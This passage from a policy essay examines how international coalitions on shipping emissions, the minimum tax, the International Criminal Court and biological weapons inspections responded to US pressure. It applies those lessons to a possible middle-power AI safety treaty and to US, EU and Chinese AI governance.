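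It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. In a comment in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, researchers at University College London first took the changed positions as evidence that the pressure had worked. A week later, in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*, they still considered the pressure central but found the full explanation difficult to break down. Some governments had doubts of their own, and the State Department says it helped them vote against the plan. Many of the countries that had resisted adoption returned the following week to negotiate the details of how the framework would work, so they may have feared the vote more than the policy.

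#### What happened in 2026

The United States continued to oppose the framework. *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt, 2026) describes a draft State Department cable that called for ending the framework and ruled out any replacement with a charge or a fund. Support for the framework still recovered. At the IMO's spring meeting, 59 states backed it as the basis for further work, including five that had voted for delay and ten that had abstained or taken no position, according to a UCL count in World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. An alternative from Argentina, Liberia and Panama with no charge or fund had 24 supporters.

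But a simple majority was not enough to adopt the framework, and there was no vote at the December meeting. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice later (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members instead approved an outline for a new text. Under the outline, companies that miss their targets could invest in clean shipping projects, and earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund (Carbon Brief (2026), in *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*). The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than first planned.

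The threats therefore did lasting damage, even though some governments changed their minds again. At the start of 2025, supporters of the framework were negotiating how strong it should be, but by the end of 2026 they were negotiating with its opponents over whether to have a charge at all. The EU still charges ships for emissions through its own carbon market, so part of the policy survives in one region.

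### The global minimum tax

In 2021 nearly 140 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. If a country taxes a company's profits at less than that, it can collect the difference itself. If it doesn't, the company's home government can, and if the home government does nothing either, other countries where the company operates can. This last rule was meant to counter free riding by letting members tax companies whose own governments stayed outside.

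It was also the rule the United States most objected to. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. He also vowed to retaliate against countries that used it to tax American companies (Insurance Journal's *G7 Agrees to Avoid Higher Taxes for US and UK Companies* (2025)). Republicans in Congress then drafted section 899, nicknamed the "revenge tax", which would have imposed extra taxes on companies and investors from those countries.

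This threat targeted rich countries with large investments in the United States, and they gave in quickly. In June 2025 the G7 (2025) agreed that American groups should be exempt from top-up taxes collected by other home governments or by third countries, and described the removal of section 899 as "crucial" to this understanding. Congress dropped the section. In January 2026 all 147 jurisdictions now in the tax talks, including China and India, accepted the exemption.

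Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) argues that the EU had more bargaining power than it used. Its market is large enough for it to tax American subsidiaries effectively, and it could have told Washington that changing EU tax law requires the consent of every member state. It held back because it feared retaliation. British companies had also told their government they were worried about section 899. Those companies would have paid for a confrontation, while the benefit of taxing their American competitors would have been spread across the whole public.

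To see what the exemption is worth, suppose an American and a German company each earn 100 in a country that taxes profits at 5% and 100 in one that taxes them at 25%. The German company owes another 10 on its low-taxed profits. The American company is instead subject to a separate American minimum tax of 14%, which is based on its average tax rate worldwide. That average is 15%, so the company owes nothing more.

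If the low-tax country collects its own top-up tax, however, both companies pay the extra 10. Bruegel counts 46 jurisdictions with such a tax, including most of those with low or no corporate tax. The European Commission (2026) notes that American companies in the EU still have to pay it. Zorka Milin, a tax campaigner quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, thinks the new arrangement "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. That seems right, because members kept the agreement by giving up most of their power over companies from the country that had left.

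### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It can prosecute citizens of a non-member if the crime took place in a member state, so American soldiers could in theory face trial there. Simmons (2009) notes in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* that more than half of the world's states had joined by 2007, despite opposition from the United States, Russia, China and India.

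The Bush administration asked governments to sign bilateral agreements promising never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. A 2002 law cut off military aid to the court's member countries that refused to sign, except NATO members and some other allies, and Congress later cut off economic aid to countries that refused. About 100 governments signed, but fewer than half of the court's members did.

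*Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (Kelley, 2007) finds that American power and the threat of losing military aid only partly explain which governments signed. Many that refused stressed the court's moral value and the importance of keeping a commitment they had made. Some also had to consider the EU, which opposed the agreements in the form Washington wanted. Bulgaria, Slovakia, Slovenia and the Baltic states, which were about to join both NATO and the EU, refused and lost their military aid in July 2003, but President Bush restored it within months.

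The aid cuts also hurt the United States by weakening its ties with foreign armies, especially in Latin America. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared some of the cuts to shooting oneself in the foot, and Congress had lifted the restrictions on military aid by 2008. No member left the court during the campaign.

#### Sanctions on the staff

In February 2025, after the court's judges had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, President Trump authorized sanctions on people who worked on such cases. By the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. Such sanctions cut people off from American banks, payment cards and online services, and many European banks comply too.

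Seventy-nine member states declared their support for the court, but a declaration cannot restore a judge's access to credit cards. The EU has a law that can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions, but it had not applied the law to these sanctions by the end of 2025. The court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. An international laboratory for testing AI would be even more exposed, because it would need American models and probably American cloud computing.

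A few members have left the court or begun to leave, but none appears to have done so because of an American threat. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, after the court's prosecutor began examining killings in each country. Hungary, whose government was friendly with Trump's, announced its withdrawal in April 2025 while hosting Netanyahu, whom it was obliged to arrest. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, whose military governments are close to Russia, announced theirs that September.

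The court has kept nearly all its members, but pressure may have had more effect on which cases it pursues. In 2020 the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor, who was investigating alleged crimes in Afghanistan by American forces as well as by the Taliban. Her successor announced in 2021 that he would give low priority to the alleged American crimes. He cited limited resources and the gravity of the other crimes. Those reasons may be the whole explanation, but the court may also have become more cautious about a powerful outsider.

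### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. Under the protocol, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits from inspectors, and accept investigations if another state accused them of cheating.

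The United States belonged to the convention and took part in the talks. In July 2001 it rejected the draft protocol and said no changes could make it acceptable. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheater but could expose American defense work and drug companies' trade secrets. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and the group has not met since.

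The United States could block the 2001 negotiations on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention without threatening anyone, because the talks required consensus. The other governments could have moved the negotiations elsewhere, as Canada had done with landmines four years earlier, but nobody did. Inspections that excluded the American biotechnology industry, the world's largest, would have been worth much less than a mine ban that excluded American mines. Several other governments, including China, Iran and Pakistan, also disliked parts of the draft and could let the United States take the blame for its failure.

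The convention itself lost no members. In 2022 its members set up a working group on strengthening it, and verification was on the agenda again. In September 2025 Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI for verification. So the United States may support inspection of a specific danger if it designs the inspection system.

### What made coalitions give way

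| Agreement | In force when the pressure came? | Who would suffer from resisting | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping framework | no | individual states, many of them small | a weaker draft |
| Minimum tax | yes, in national laws | companies and investors in rich countries | the tax, with an exemption for American groups |
| International Criminal Court | yes | aid recipients, later the court's staff | the court, with most of its members |
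| Biological weapons protocol | no | nobody | no protocol |

The agreements already in force survived, and the others stalled. Four cases are few, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Before adoption, supporters need a majority or a consensus, and an opponent only has to keep governments from acting. Once an agreement is in force, the opponent has to persuade each government to repeal a law or break a promise, which takes more effort and draws more criticism at home.

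The months between agreeing on a text and adopting it are therefore dangerous. If the IMO had been able to adopt the framework in April 2025, the United States would have had to undo a decision that 63 states had just made. An AI coalition could shorten this period, or ask members to pass the main rules into national law before the treaty opens for signature.

Dependence on the outsider also matters, but not in a simple way. Small countries with large shipping registries gave in, and so did the EU over the minimum tax. Several poor countries, however, accepted aid cuts rather than sign away part of their commitment to the court. Whether a country gives in seems to depend more on how much it would lose, relative to the value of the agreement, than on its wealth. Resisting is also easier for a government that needs another partner's approval, as the candidates for EU membership did.

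None of the coalitions did much to share the costs of resistance. Nobody offered to compensate the Philippines for lost seafaring jobs. In 2023 the EU adopted a law that lets it retaliate jointly when another country uses economic pressure to change its policies, but it did not use the law over the minimum tax. Even within the EU, two members broke from the common position on shipping on the day of the vote. These cases show that coalitions without cost sharing were easy to split, but they provide little evidence on whether cost sharing would work.

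In all four cases, the United States was defending Americans from rules made by others. The shipping charge would have applied to American ships, the tax to American companies, the court's jurisdiction to American soldiers and the inspections to American laboratories. By contrast, Washington did not punish other countries for staying in the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own target. A middle-power AI treaty would probably attract little opposition if it bound only its members' own developers, and much more if it restricted American companies. But it would have to restrict those companies to reduce the danger directly.

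### American policy towards AI agreements

The second Trump administration opposes international control of AI more consistently than it opposes cooperation. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, Vice President Vance warned foreign governments against tightening rules on American technology companies. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan criticized international bodies for burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and promised to counter Chinese influence in them. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, while 117 states voted in favor.

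There is no public record of Washington threatening a government for signing an AI safety declaration. The closest case is the draft State Department letter warning members of its supply-chain group against "duplicative initiatives". This restraint is weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a demanding treaty, because the declarations so far have placed no legal duties on American companies.

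### Pressure on European AI rules

The EU's AI Act does place such duties on them, and it has met more resistance. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to object to a draft code of practice for the most capable models. In August Trump threatened countries with new tariffs and limits on chip exports if their digital taxes or regulations hurt American technology companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules.

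The EU has retreated on some points. In February 2025, the same week as Vance's speech, the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposal to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. In November it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

Europe had its own reasons for both decisions. Two months before Trump won the 2024 election, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. The technical standards that companies needed in order to follow the high-risk rules were late. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year delay. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, denied that American pressure had caused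 the withdrawal of the liability proposal.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British institute Chatham House, attributes Europe's retreat to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth, without ranking them. It also notes that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the act's requirements for general-purpose models before it passed. They did so in 2023, when Joe Biden was president and no one in Washington was threatening tariffs over AI. Their lobbying suggests that Europe would have loosened some of its rules anyway, though American pressure probably strengthened the officials who wanted to.

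The rules that matter most for frontier AI have fared better. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that Washington had objected to, but Meta refused. As with the agreements above, Europe kept the rules that already applied and moved to postpone those not yet in force. The late standards are a more ordinary explanation for the delay, so this case only modestly supports the pattern.

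### China's alternative institutions

China presents itself as a supporter of global AI governance, preferably through the UN. In July 2025 it published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Both emphasize development, shared infrastructure and a larger role for poorer countries. China also criticizes export controls and small groups of allies for excluding those countries.

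These proposals would not limit what Chinese developers can build. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China's support for governance therefore does not, for now, include the inspections that a limit on frontier development would need.

China competes for governments' attention, but it does not seem to have threatened them for joining other countries' AI agreements. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries care more about access to computing power and data than about writing their own rules. An organization that offers them this access may be more attractive than a treaty that offers safety inspections. A government can belong to both unless Washington makes it choose, so the Chinese organization is a smaller danger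 to a safety treaty than American sanctions would be.

### The American case against AI treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that agreements on AI will never bind illiberal states, which cheat when their security is at stake. They warn that if the United States limited its industry, its rivals would use the time to catch up or pull ahead. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance. Nuclear weapons need rare and bulky materials, but inspecting an AI system would require deep access to models, data and code, which neither governments nor companies are likely to grant.

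The history of biological weapons is the best evidence for this view. The United States gave up its program in 1969 and joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union also joined, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The convention restrained the United States, which meant to comply, but it had no verification system, so Soviet membership helped conceal the program.

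The race model also supports part of the argument. In it, the United States gave up far more by holding back alone than anyone else did. That is a reason to reject limits that China escapes, but not a treaty that takes effect only when both have joined and inspectors are in place. Restraint by other countries leaves the United States further ahead, so it has a reason to oppose an agreement among them only when their rules apply to American companies.

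The calculation also depends on how dangerous the technology is. McBride and Thierer regard fears of new biological or nuclear threats from AI as overblown, so they see much to lose and little to gain from slowing down. In the earlier example, the leader preferred an agreement once the chance of disaster passed 21%. Someone who thinks the chance is well above that can accept everything McBride and Thierer write about Chinese ambitions and still want a treaty.

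Verification is the harder problem. The United States rejected biological inspections partly because they might reveal its secrets, and China objects to AI inspections for similar reasons. Each government can then cite the lack of reliable checks as a reason not to trust the other. Better technology might solve this problem. For example, chips could prove how their owner had used them without revealing the model. Middle powers could develop and test such methods in their own data centers, and the United States would have little reason to punish them for it.
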